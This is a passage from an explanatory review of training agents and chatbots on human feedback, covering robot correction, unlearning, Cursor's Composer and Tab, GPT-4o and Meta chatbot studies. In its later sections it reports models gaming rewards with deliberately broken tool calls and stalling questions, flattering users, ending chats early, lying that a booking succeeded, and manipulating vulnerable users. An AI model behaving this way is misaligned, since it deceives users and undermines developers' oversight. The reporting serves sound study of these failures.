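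Bignold and colleagues solved this by letting the advice fade. The agent at first followed stored advice 80% of the time, and that probability fell by 5% each episode, so the agent came to rely on its own Q-values. Fading works if the user and the designer want the same thing and the user is sometimes mistaken about how to achieve it. At the hospital junction, it would bring back the fault the user had corrected.

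Adding exceptions lets a user narrow a rule without giving it up. Bignold and colleagues store advice as ripple-down rules, in which each rule keeps a record of the situation that prompted it. Suppose a user tells the hospital robot at 11 p.m. to always go right at the junction, then sees it take the slow route at 2 p.m. The program shows the two situations side by side, the user points out the different time, and the program adds an exception for daytime. The user doesn't need to know what other rules exist, but does have to see the robot make the mistake.

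### Whether users can tell that an update helped

Users may assume that their feedback has improved the agent. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people recruited online, who watched an agent collect coloured balls in a grid with patches of lava and gave a better action wherever they disagreed with it. The program then switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched their corrections. This happened five times. The researchers told participants how many points each ball was worth and warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

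One group saw only a notice that the agent had changed. The others saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Depending on the group, the comparison used the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The warning was justified, because in the group that received only a notice, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board the participant had corrected, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 boards. When an update lowered that average, people who saw the corrected board made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, while those who saw the board with the largest difference were right 72.7% of the time. Yet both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, and people who saw the corrected board felt they had a better view of what their feedback had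 done.

So checking a correction where it was made is a poor way to find out whether it has spread too far. The best method here found the most revealing board by scoring both policies with the same points that participants were trying to earn. A program usually lacks this information, and one that knew a real user's preferences this well would hardly need their feedback. Without it, a program could look for situations in which the old and new policies act differently. For a Mario patch, it could show situations that match the patch but otherwise look as different as possible from the corrected one.

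Solomon and colleagues also replaced one complete policy with another, instead of training the agent on each person's corrections. People might find it harder to judge smaller changes, or changes to a robot whose behaviour they can't score in points.

### The robot that never met the user

Rejecting an update is easy if the program has kept the old policy and nobody has corrected the robot since. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied the harder case, in which several people have trained the robot in turn and the operator later has to remove the effect of one person's training, perhaps because that person has withdrawn consent or their corrections were wrong.

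In the main simulated task, a robot carries an object through a low or a high gap in a wall. User A prefers the low gap, while B and C prefer the high one. They also differ in where they want the object, and C limits the robot's speed. Each user is a program with fixed preferences and has four sessions of ten attempts. After each session, the robot trains by imitation. Half of each training batch comes from the latest corrections, a quarter from earlier sessions, and a quarter from the original demonstrations. The researchers repeated the main tests on a simulated arm.

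The standard of comparison is the robot that would exist if the removed user had never taken part. Pathak and Krishna created it by rerunning the whole process without that user, with the same random numbers for everyone else. This robot can differ from one trained on the other users' recorded corrections. For example, if A has taught the robot to use the low gap, B sees it heading there and corrects that. Without A, B would have seen the robot behave differently and might have corrected something else. A real operator can't ask people to repeat weeks of corrections, but a program can repeat them exactly.

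Even two runs with the same users end up slightly different, because training involves chance. The noise floor is the measured average distance between such runs. A removal method can't be expected to get much closer to the target robot than that.

When users took over fully, replay brought the robot to within the noise floor of the target. The program restored the policy saved just before the removed user's first session, then repeated all the later sessions in order, except that user's. The robot's final distance from the target was 0.91 times the noise floor in the delivery task and 0.90 times in the arm task.

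Deleting the user's corrections and retraining on everything else in one pass worked less well, leaving the delivery robot at a distance of 1.30 times the noise floor. To find out why, the researchers had every user correct the original robot instead of the current one, so that no user's corrections could depend on another's. The distance was still 1.30 times the noise floor, so the main problem was that retraining mixed all the sessions together. The original process trained the robot on the latest sessions last, which gave them more influence over its final behaviour. Replaying the sessions in a random order also increased the distance.

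An operator who may need to remove one person's corrections should log who made each correction, the order of the updates and their random seeds. The program can then use this record to repeat the training, so it doesn't need to save a copy of the policy after every session.

### Why a nudge carries earlier users' habits

No method that Pathak and Krishna tested reached the target reliably when users only nudged the robot. When nudged, as in a BlenDAgger takeover, the robot carries out a mixture of the user's action and its own, then trains on that mixture. Suppose +1 means heading straight for the high gap and −1 means heading straight for the low one. User A has taught the robot to choose −1, user B wants +1, and B's action makes up 30% of the mixture. The robot then carries out and trains on −0.4, which still heads low. Without A's teaching, the robot would have chosen 0, and the mixture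 would have been +0.3.

| | Robot taught by A | Robot that never met A |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own action | −1 | 0 |
| Recorded when B takes over | +1 | +1 |
| Recorded when B nudges | −0.4 | +0.3 |

In the left-hand column, B's nudge (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4) still steers the robot toward the low gap, but less directly. The nudge was a sensible step away from what the robot was doing, but it contains A's habit. If the operator deletes all of A's corrections, −0.4 remains in the data under B's name. A takeover is recorded as +1 either way, so it doesn't carry the habit in this way.

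When the user's share was between 20% and 60%, replay ended farther from the target than training noise could explain. At 30%, the distance was 1.50 times the noise floor in the delivery task and 1.69 times in the arm task. For shares from 20% to 45%, the proportion of test runs in which the robot followed the removed user's preferences was also 2.4 to 5.8 percentage points higher than it should have been. Replay worked about as well as noise allowed when the share was 10%, and when it was 80% or more and the user had almost full control.

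Trying to repair the records by subtracting the robot's old action from each one did worse than plain replay in the experiments, for every share tested. In the example, B moved the robot from −1 to −0.4, a nudge of +0.6. Adding that nudge to the action of a robot without A's influence gives 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, twice the correct value of 0.3. The nudge was large because the robot was so far from what B wanted, and B would have nudged a closer robot less.

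Pathak and Krishna also rebuilt the records using each user's true preferred action, which a real operator wouldn't know. For shares up to 30%, this removed 43% to 64% of the error in the robot's preferences, but its actions were still about as far from the target overall. The remaining error arose because the removed user had changed which situations the other users saw, and no log contains the corrections those users would have given in situations that never arose.

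This is a drawback of BlenDAgger. Smith and colleagues found that beginners supplied 43% of the action on average and the researchers 50%, both within the range where replay failed in the simulation. The simulation doesn't exactly match their experiment, because the shares there varied from moment to moment. Blending helped those robots learn, but it may make one person's influence harder to remove later.

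One possible compromise is to let the robot carry out the blended action but train it only on the user's part. The records would then contain less of what earlier users had taught the robot, although those users would still have influenced where the corrections took place. Smith and colleagues tried this training method in their simulated coffee task for a different reason, and the robot succeeded in 23% of attempts after three rounds, compared with 27% for the full method. Neither paper tests whether it makes removal easier.

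### Continuing to train without the user

An operator might stop accepting one person's corrections and let the others retrain the robot. Pathak and Krishna tested this with H, a user who prefers to put the object down just outside the target area. In the arm task, the robot succeeded in 33% of attempts after training with H, compared with 60% without that training. The tendency to miss the target faded quickly because the remaining users corrected it whenever it appeared.

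H also preferred one of the gaps, and that habit lasted longer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the delivery robot used H's gap than a robot that had never met H did. All the remaining users preferred the other gap and took over fully when they disagreed with the robot.

| Further rounds of training | H's old corrections kept | H's old corrections deleted |
|---|---|---|
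| 0 | 66 | 66 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 1 |

H had left, but a quarter of each training batch still came from stored earlier sessions, including H's. With H's corrections kept, the habit was still at 15% of its initial size after eight rounds. Deleting them and changing nothing else reduced it to 2%. When the remaining users disagreed about which gap to use, the habit disappeared whether or not H's corrections were deleted.

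Nudges were easier to undo. When H only nudged the robot, with a share of 30%, the habit started at 17 points instead of 66 and disappeared within two rounds if the other users noticed every mistake. A nudge teaches the robot less, so later users have less to correct, although nobody can restore the robot exactly as it would have been without H.

More drastic methods made the robot perform worse. Training the arm to increase its error on the removed user's corrections reduced its success rate from 76% to 54%. Giving each user a separate add-on network, then deleting one, reduced it to 2%, because training had made the add-ons depend on each other.

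The operator also has to know which user to remove. Replaying the log without each user in turn gives a ranking of the users' influence. With two ordinary users and H, this method ranked H first in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users whose preferences were random, its ranking agreed only weakly with the true one and was no better than counting each user's corrections.

These users were perfectly consistent, and each corrected the robot in only one way. Real people change their minds and mix nudges with takeovers, which could make their influence harder to separate. The effects were also small: all of a user's influence together moved the robot only 1 to 1.75 times the noise floor from the target. Because the robot learned by imitation, it is unclear how far the results apply to agents that learn from rewards. A Q-learning agent might lose a removed user's habit by itself if the habit earned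 less task reward, but task reward would give it no reason to prefer one of two equally quick gaps.

### Traces in a real robot

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, tested ways to remove the effect of bad demonstrations on a real robot arm. They trained the arm on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup, 30 of which taught it to let go in the wrong place and knock over the target object. The trained arm succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts. Further training on the good demonstrations raised this to 9. An edit that redirected the arm's actions around the point of release raised it to 18, close to the 20 achieved by retraining without the bad demonstrations.

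But the edited policy still contained clear traces of the demonstrations. The researchers checked whether it fitted the removed examples more closely than similar ones not used to train it. A score of 0.5 would mean the two groups were indistinguishable on this test, and 1 that they were perfectly separated. The edited policy scored 1.000, the same as before the edit, while the retrained one scored 0.639. The edit changed the policy around the mistake, which made up only 8.6% of the removed recordings, and left much of what it had learned from the rest intact. None of the edits Li and colleagues tested matched retraining in both behaviour and traces.

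The edit may be enough for somebody who only wants the arm to stop knocking things over, but it is less likely to satisfy a person who has withdrawn consent. Retraining was a suitable standard here because people had recorded the demonstrations in advance, so removing some of them didn't change what the others would have contained. For corrections made while a robot is still learning, the operator would need the ordered log to replay them, and that log contains the removed person's data. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend that, once the replay is finished, the operator delete the log and every copy of the policy saved after that person's first session.

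## Coding assistants and chatbots trained on users' reactions

The people in the earlier studies knew they were correcting a robot or a game character, and a careful operator could log who made each correction. Companies can also train a model on the reactions of millions of people who are using it for their own purposes. A programmer who rejects a suggested line of code mostly wants to clear it from the screen, but the company can count the rejection as a negative reward and use it to change the model for everyone.

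Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described training two of its models on users' reactions. Tab suggests the next edit as the user types. Composer is a coding agent that takes a request in words, then reads files, runs commands and changes the code. Cursor published these descriptions before SpaceX finished buying the company. Cursor (2026) announced the completion of the purchase in August. The product is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

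### When a suggestion is worth making

Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and can respond to each with a suggestion or with nothing. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing.

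If p is the chance that the user accepts, r the reward for acceptance and c the size of the penalty for rejection, a suggestion earns on average

pr − (1 − p)c

Making no suggestion earns 0, so a suggestion is worth making when its chance of acceptance, p, is greater than c / (r + c), where r is the reward for an accepted suggestion and c is the penalty for a rejected one. With Cursor's values, that threshold is 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The threshold depends only on the ratio of penalty to reward, so making both ten times larger would leave it at 25%. Raising the penalty alone to 0.75 would move it to 50%, and the model would make far fewer suggestions.

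Cursor chose to change Tab's own policy with a policy-gradient method rather than train a separate program to hide weak suggestions. GitHub Copilot reportedly used such a program in 2022, with a cut-off of 15%. The policy-gradient method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

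The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the 79 that the new model made in the same situations, and reject 49 instead of 70. So the gain was probably fewer interruptions.

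Acceptance is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a model could raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only trivial edits. That may be one reason why Cursor's real reward also considers the size of a suggestion. Developers also have to define a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training in which the program records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A user who reads slowly or is interrupted therefore penalises a suggestion they may have liked.

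### A new Composer every five hours

Composer learned most of its skills in simulated coding sessions. But it is easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out, so Cursor also trains the model on real users' reactions. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
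2. A program turns those responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
4. Cursor tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it if there are none.

A cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Cursor then compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. With the improved model, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the codebase, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

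These improvements are small, and their importance is hard to judge without the original rates. If 10% of replies originally expressed dissatisfaction and the reduction is relative, the new rate would be about 9.7%. Cursor also gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Still, the test measured what people did in their own work, which most experiments in the earlier sections could not.

One person training one TAMER agent can press a key and look for a change in its next few moves. A Cursor user typically reacts within an hour of an edit, and that reaction, together with other users' reactions, then affects a model released hours later. No single user can check whether their reaction had the effect they intended, or even notice that they helped train the model.

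The reactions are also harder to interpret than deliberate praise or blame. People delete good code because their plans have changed and keep bad code because they haven't tested it. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy and say that training needs large batches of data to make progress. Averaging the reactions, like combining ratings in *Pref-GUIDE*, can let the majority outvote a programmer who wants something unusual. Cursor was exploring versions for particular organisations, which would reduce this problem without giving each user their own agent.

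### Two ways to escape a penalty

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and sometimes it gets the format of a call wrong. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls from training. Composer then learned to send broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples were never penalized.

Cursor hasn't published Composer's rewards, but Tab's values illustrate why this happens. On a task with a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt gets an average reward of −0.15, so training makes honest attempts less likely. A broken call causes no update, just as a reward of 0 would, so broken calls become more likely as honest attempts become less likely. On a task with a 60% chance of success, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.35, and a broken call has no advantage. Broken calls are therefore an advantage only on hard tasks, which is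 where Composer used them.

The fix was to keep the broken calls and count them as negative examples. If a broken call gets a reward of −0.25, the same as a failed attempt, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success. On the hard task, for example, an honest attempt averages −0.15, compared with −0.25 for a broken call.

The second failure was harder to fix because the behaviour was sometimes desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but asking never became the worse option because of a quirk in the reward function. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward function to stabilise the share of responses with edits, which would otherwise have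 kept falling steeply.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula. Penalising every question as heavily as a failed edit would stop the evasion, but it would also stop many useful questions. One possibility is a smaller penalty. With Tab's values and a penalty of 0.1 per question, an edit becomes the better choice once its chance of success exceeds 15%, compared with 25% when questions carry no penalty. Another possibility is to give the question some credit for the edit that follows it. If the user's answer raises the chance of success from 20% to 80%, the average reward for the later edit rises from −0.05 to 0.55, so a useful question would receive much more reward than a stalling one.

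Both failures, then, have the same cause. An agent gains from an evasive action if the reward the program records for that action, e, is higher than the average reward for an honest attempt:

e > pr − (1 − p)c

When e is 0, this is the condition under which Tab stays silent. Cursor designed the reward so that Tab would do nothing when success is unlikely, but it accidentally left Composer a similar option. A harsher penalty for failure makes the problem worse, because honest attempts then lose more reward while the escape still carries no penalty. The Road Runner agent that died in a corner the Blocker didn't recognise had found the same kind of escape.

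Discarding data can create such an option even if nobody thinks of it as part of the reward. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a study in which leaving out attempts that exceeded the maximum length made the model's outputs grow too quickly. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving these attempts out and kept them in.

Users' complaints expose a fault only if users can see it and the complaint affects the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the model learns from real users, because people trying to get work done will object, but this is only partly true of their own examples. Cursor found the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and the broken calls exploited a data-discarding rule that users never saw.

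### The flattering GPT-4o update

Positive reinforcement fails differently, by making the model repeat whatever people like. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

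One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The user ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

Several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 higher.

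| Weights | Frank answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Main reward 100% | 0.20 |
| Main reward 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08 |
| Main reward 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04 |

Either new signal alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but with both the model learns to flatter.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch this. Its automated evaluations generally looked good but didn't measure flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval was a weak check because the model had been trained partly to win that approval, so the same bias affected both the training and the test.

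By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. This was a direct policy change for every user at once, and it required no retraining. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will test for flattery before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

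In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But it didn't show how much of the model's flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI published no test of it without those ratings. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

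### Hearts and goodbyes

A live experiment at Meta isolated the effect of user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight heart reactions had in training. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so the researchers trained a model to predict which messages would get one and used its predictions as a reward. Separate rewards covered helpfulness and safety. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

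| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training increased hearts, but they remained rare. A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when many came from the same people.

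People often use a heart to end a conversation pleasantly, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. A heart on a farewell may be thanks for the whole conversation, but the program credited it to the farewell, and the model learned to end conversations early. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time.

Han and colleagues saw this repetitive behaviour only in the version with the larger weight, and considered the one with the smaller weight a healthy balance. But the smaller-weight version also said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline did. The smaller-weight version had apparently begun to learn the same behaviour, but too weakly for it to be obvious in individual conversations. The researchers suggest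 rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores highly for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would get no reward when the user still needs help.

### Approval from people who cannot see the failure

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulation that training on approval could produce behavior worse than flattery. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had been through safety training and at first almost always behaved well.

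In one test, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. The false claim avoided the penalty, as Composer's broken calls did, but it also earned good ratings because the user would find out only after giving the rating.

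In another test, users described a temptation such as drug use and approved of answers that encouraged it. When every user reacted this way, the chatbot learned to encourage all of them. The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible and gave those users background details suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss this, because 98% of conversations would look normal.

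As a remedy, adding safety examples throughout training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give its developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though subtler manipulation sometimes remained.

These users were programs, and the researchers chose reactions that would reward bad behaviour. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from such approval but doesn't measure how often real people would give it. The booking test assumes the least about users, since anyone might thank a chatbot for a booking they believe it made.

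### Hints at the point of the mistake

A rating at the end of a long coding session does little to correct one mistake in the middle. Suppose Composer tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The error hardly affects its final reward, and the reward doesn't show which call was wrong.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct the mistake directly. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how it works:

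1. Cursor finds the point where the model could have done better and writes a short hint, such as a list of the available tools.
2. The program inserts the hint into the text the model had in front of it at that point.
3. The model, with the hint, assigns new probabilities to what it could write next.
4. Training moves the probabilities it assigns without the hint towards the new ones, for that turn only.

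Without the hint, the model might give the missing tool a probability of 60% and a suitable one 30%. With the hint, it might give them 5% and 85%. Training then makes the model less likely to call the missing tool and more likely to call the suitable one, even without the hint. In this method, called self-distillation, the same model acts as the teacher when it has the hint and as the student when it doesn't.

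The hint is a direct policy change. Unlike the override at the hospital junction, it changes what the model has learned, so the correction should still apply when the hint is gone. But it isn't quite a correction in real time, and Cursor, not the user, writes the hints. Cursor used them for coding style, communication and tool calls, alongside the usual reward for the whole session. It gives no comparison with and without hints, so it is unknown how much they contributed to Composer 2.5's improvement.

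*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that using a complete record of a successful attempt as the hint could leave an agent worse than before training. The teacher rewarded copying that attempt instead of making the right decision at that moment. The paper's method, HINT, condenses what happened later into feedback about a single turn. In one of its examples, an agent invents a customer's personal details, looks them up and learns only that the user was not found. A useful hint at that turn would presumably be to ask the customer for them.

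### Learning from what users write back

A user's complaint about an answer serves as a hint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses these follow-up messages for self-distillation, without ratings or a reward model. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model says yes but adds a few unnecessary words, and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

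The program shows the model this complaint together with the original question, and recalculates the probability of each token in its first answer. The advantage of a token is

log (probability with the complaint / probability without it)

If the probability of continuing after "YES" falls from 50% to 5%, the advantage is log 0.1, or −2.3, so training makes the extra words less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 60% to 66%, its advantage is about 0.1, and training reinforces it slightly. One sentence from the user therefore lets training reinforce part of the answer and penalise the rest, whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to all of it.

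When the user's follow-up is an unrelated sum rather than a correction, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. This handles ambiguous reactions better than counting every unaccepted suggestion as a rejection.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations between people and earlier chatbots. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on every benchmark, such as instruction following, where its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on a test of general answer quality, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard prompts in mathematics and coding. Most of the conversations contained some sign of feedback. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly selected conversations instead, its gains were smaller and its score on the hard prompts fell a little.

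The method can also adapt a model to one person. A simulated user wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed its behaviour. However, the same language model played both the user and the judge, and a real person would be less consistent. Fifty written replies is also a lot to ask of a user, although people may write many of them anyway in normal use.

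*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) takes a similar approach, but the model answers again after receiving written feedback, and training makes its first attempts more like its improved second ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues only rescore the first answer, so their method can use old conversations without generating new answers. Both methods depend on the model understanding the feedback well enough to improve, which may be why the gains were less reliable for weaker models.

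Written corrections avoid confusing a heart for a conversation with a heart for a goodbye, but they don't remove the incentive to please. A model could learn to flatter from "Stop contradicting me" as directly as it could learn a format from "YES or NO only". Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe behaviour over many conversations, because the method can't distinguish harmless corrections from hostile ones. They suggest including principles in the prompt that presents the user's message, to give the model grounds for resisting some corrections.

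## Tests that compare kinds of correction on the same task

To compare two kinds of correction, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only the kind of signal the user can give the agent. This is hard because a different kind of signal usually needs a different learning algorithm too.

### Telling the agent what to do, or judging what it did

In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) asked 24 people aged 18 to 62 to train two agents by voice in a game built in Minecraft. Each agent had to find an injured person and take them to the exit while avoiding radiation. One agent learned from critique, such as "That's great", using the same vote-counting method as Advise. The other learned from action advice, given with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". Each person trained both agents, in random order, and stopped training each one when it did what they wanted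 or when they had had enough.

The advice algorithm treats each instruction like a push on a sliding object:

1. When the user says "right", the agent goes right at once, whatever its Q-values.
2. It keeps going right for a set number of steps and stores "right" for each new state it passes through.
3. It then goes back to choosing its own actions with a form of Q-learning.
4. If it returns to a state with stored advice, it follows that advice again, unless the user has replaced it.

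Stored advice is a direct policy change that the task reward cannot undo. If the user said "right" once at the hospital junction, the robot would stay out of the left corridor until the user gave a different instruction there. In a simulation, four pieces of advice made the agent take a detour around the radiation from the first episode on. The detour took 12 steps instead of 10 and earned 100 points instead of 102, so an agent that only maximised the task reward would eventually have stopped taking it.

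People spent less time training agents with advice than with critique, and the advice agents earned more reward and took fewer steps per episode. People also found the advice agent less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input. The number of instructions they gave did not differ significantly between the two methods (p = 0.26), so each piece of advice seems to have achieved more than each piece of critique.

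Part of the reason is that advice conveys more information than critique. If an agent can move in four directions, the advice "left" identifies the right one immediately, whereas an agent that only receives critique needs 2.5 tries on average to find it, even if it never repeats a rejected direction. In Krening and Feigh's simulations, an agent that received advice 20% of the time learned faster than one that received critique 98% of the time.

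However, the two agents differed in more than the signal. The advice agent followed advice immediately and stored it, whereas critique only shifted the probabilities of the other agent's actions. The critique agent also relied on a program trained on film reviews to tell praise from blame. Participants said they were frustrated by feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, complicated instructions and slow reactions. They didn't mention training time or reward.

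### How much of the advantage comes from obedience

Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, kept the signal the same and varied how the agent responded to it. Novices used arrow keys to guide agents through a Minecraft maze, of which they could see only part. Each person trained four agents:

- One followed each instruction for one step.
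- One followed it for five steps.
- One followed it with a probability of 60%.
- One waited two seconds, then followed it for one step.

One experiment had 24 participants. Another had 30, and in that one falling into water ended the run with a penalty. In both, the agent that obeyed only 60% of the time took more steps and earned less reward than the others, and people found it much more frustrating. Some of the benefit that Krening and Feigh found for advice therefore probably came from the agent's obedience. If the agent had treated advice as only one of many influences on its choices, advice might have lost much of its lead over critique.

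The other three agents had more similar results. The one-step agent earned the most reward in both experiments, but the five-step agent needed the least advice in the experiment with water. The two-second delay had little effect on performance when there was no water, but it made training longer when there was, perhaps because a late turn matters more near a hazard. The five-step agent also used a different learning algorithm from the other three, so the number of steps may not explain all of its results.

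### Why late advice does less harm than late blame

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* compares the people giving the signals rather than the agents receiving them. Twenty students without machine learning experience helped an agent in Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task that Knox and Stone had used. After a five-minute introduction that explained the best strategy, ten could approve or disapprove of the car's last action, which raised or lowered its reward by 1. The other ten could tell the car to accelerate left or right, and it obeyed. Participants had half a second to respond at each step, but they could change this time limit. They could stop whenever they liked.

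The students who gave action advice did so on more than twice as many steps as the students who judged actions gave feedback (p = 0.037), and their signals were almost twice as accurate. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the students who judged actions must have been right little more than half the time at best, about the same as pressing keys at random.

The paper's main explanation is delay. Suppose the car is rolling right and the agent wrongly accelerates left. The user presses "disagree", but by then the agent has switched to accelerating right, so the blame goes to the correct action. If the user had pressed "right" equally late, the advice would still have been correct, because the best action stays the same until the car turns round. The advisers' mistakes were concentrated where the best action changes, as expected if delay is the cause. The Pac-Man results are also consistent with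 this explanation, since the volunteers gave useful praise and blame in a game that paused after every move.

Mountain Car therefore favours advice. In a task where the best action changed at every step, late advice ("left") could mislead the agent as much as late criticism ("bad"). The groups were also small, and each person helped for only one episode. The researchers counted results as significant up to p = 0.1146, which is the p-value of one of their results. The difference in accuracy is far too large for this threshold to matter, but the difference in how often people used their opportunities to intervene (p = 0.11) could easily be due to chance.

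### Correcting a robot and marking its mistakes

Instead of choosing between the two kinds of signal, a designer can offer both. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, tested a method called CEILing, in which users could steer a robot arm with a gamepad or press a button to mark its behaviour as bad. The robot first copied ten demonstrations, then practised for 100 attempts while the user watched. The program learned by imitation and gave each step a weight:

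- 1 if the user did nothing, so the robot became more likely to repeat the action
- 0 if the user had marked the behaviour as bad, until they removed the mark
- the ratio of uncorrected to corrected steps, if the user had corrected the action

If users had corrected 15% of the steps, each corrected step would count about 5.7 times (85/15) as much as an uncorrected one. A bad mark is milder than a negative reward because it leaves the step out of training without making the action less likely. When the user gives no feedback, training reinforces whatever the robot did.

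Chisari and colleagues compared CEILing with methods that used fewer of the signals, including HG-DAgger and IWR, which also learns from the robot's own moves. Twelve untrained people aged 24 to 32 practised for five minutes, then taught a simulated arm to close a microwave, push a button, lift the lid off a saucepan or unplug a charger. The figures below are averages over the four tasks.

| Method | What the robot copied after the demonstrations | Success rate | Minutes of training |
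|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Nothing more | 38% | – |
| Marks only | Its own moves, except those marked bad | 49% | 25 |
| HG-DAgger | Corrections | 73% | 21 |
| IWR | Corrections and all its own moves | 85% | 19 |
| CEILing | Corrections and its own moves, except those marked bad | 92% | 18.5 |

Corrections made the largest difference. On their own, they improved on the demonstrations by 35 percentage points, compared with 11 for marks alone. Keeping the robot's own moves added another 12 points, and letting users exclude the bad moves added 7 more. The 7-point gain is the least certain, because only a few people did each task and their results varied by about that much.

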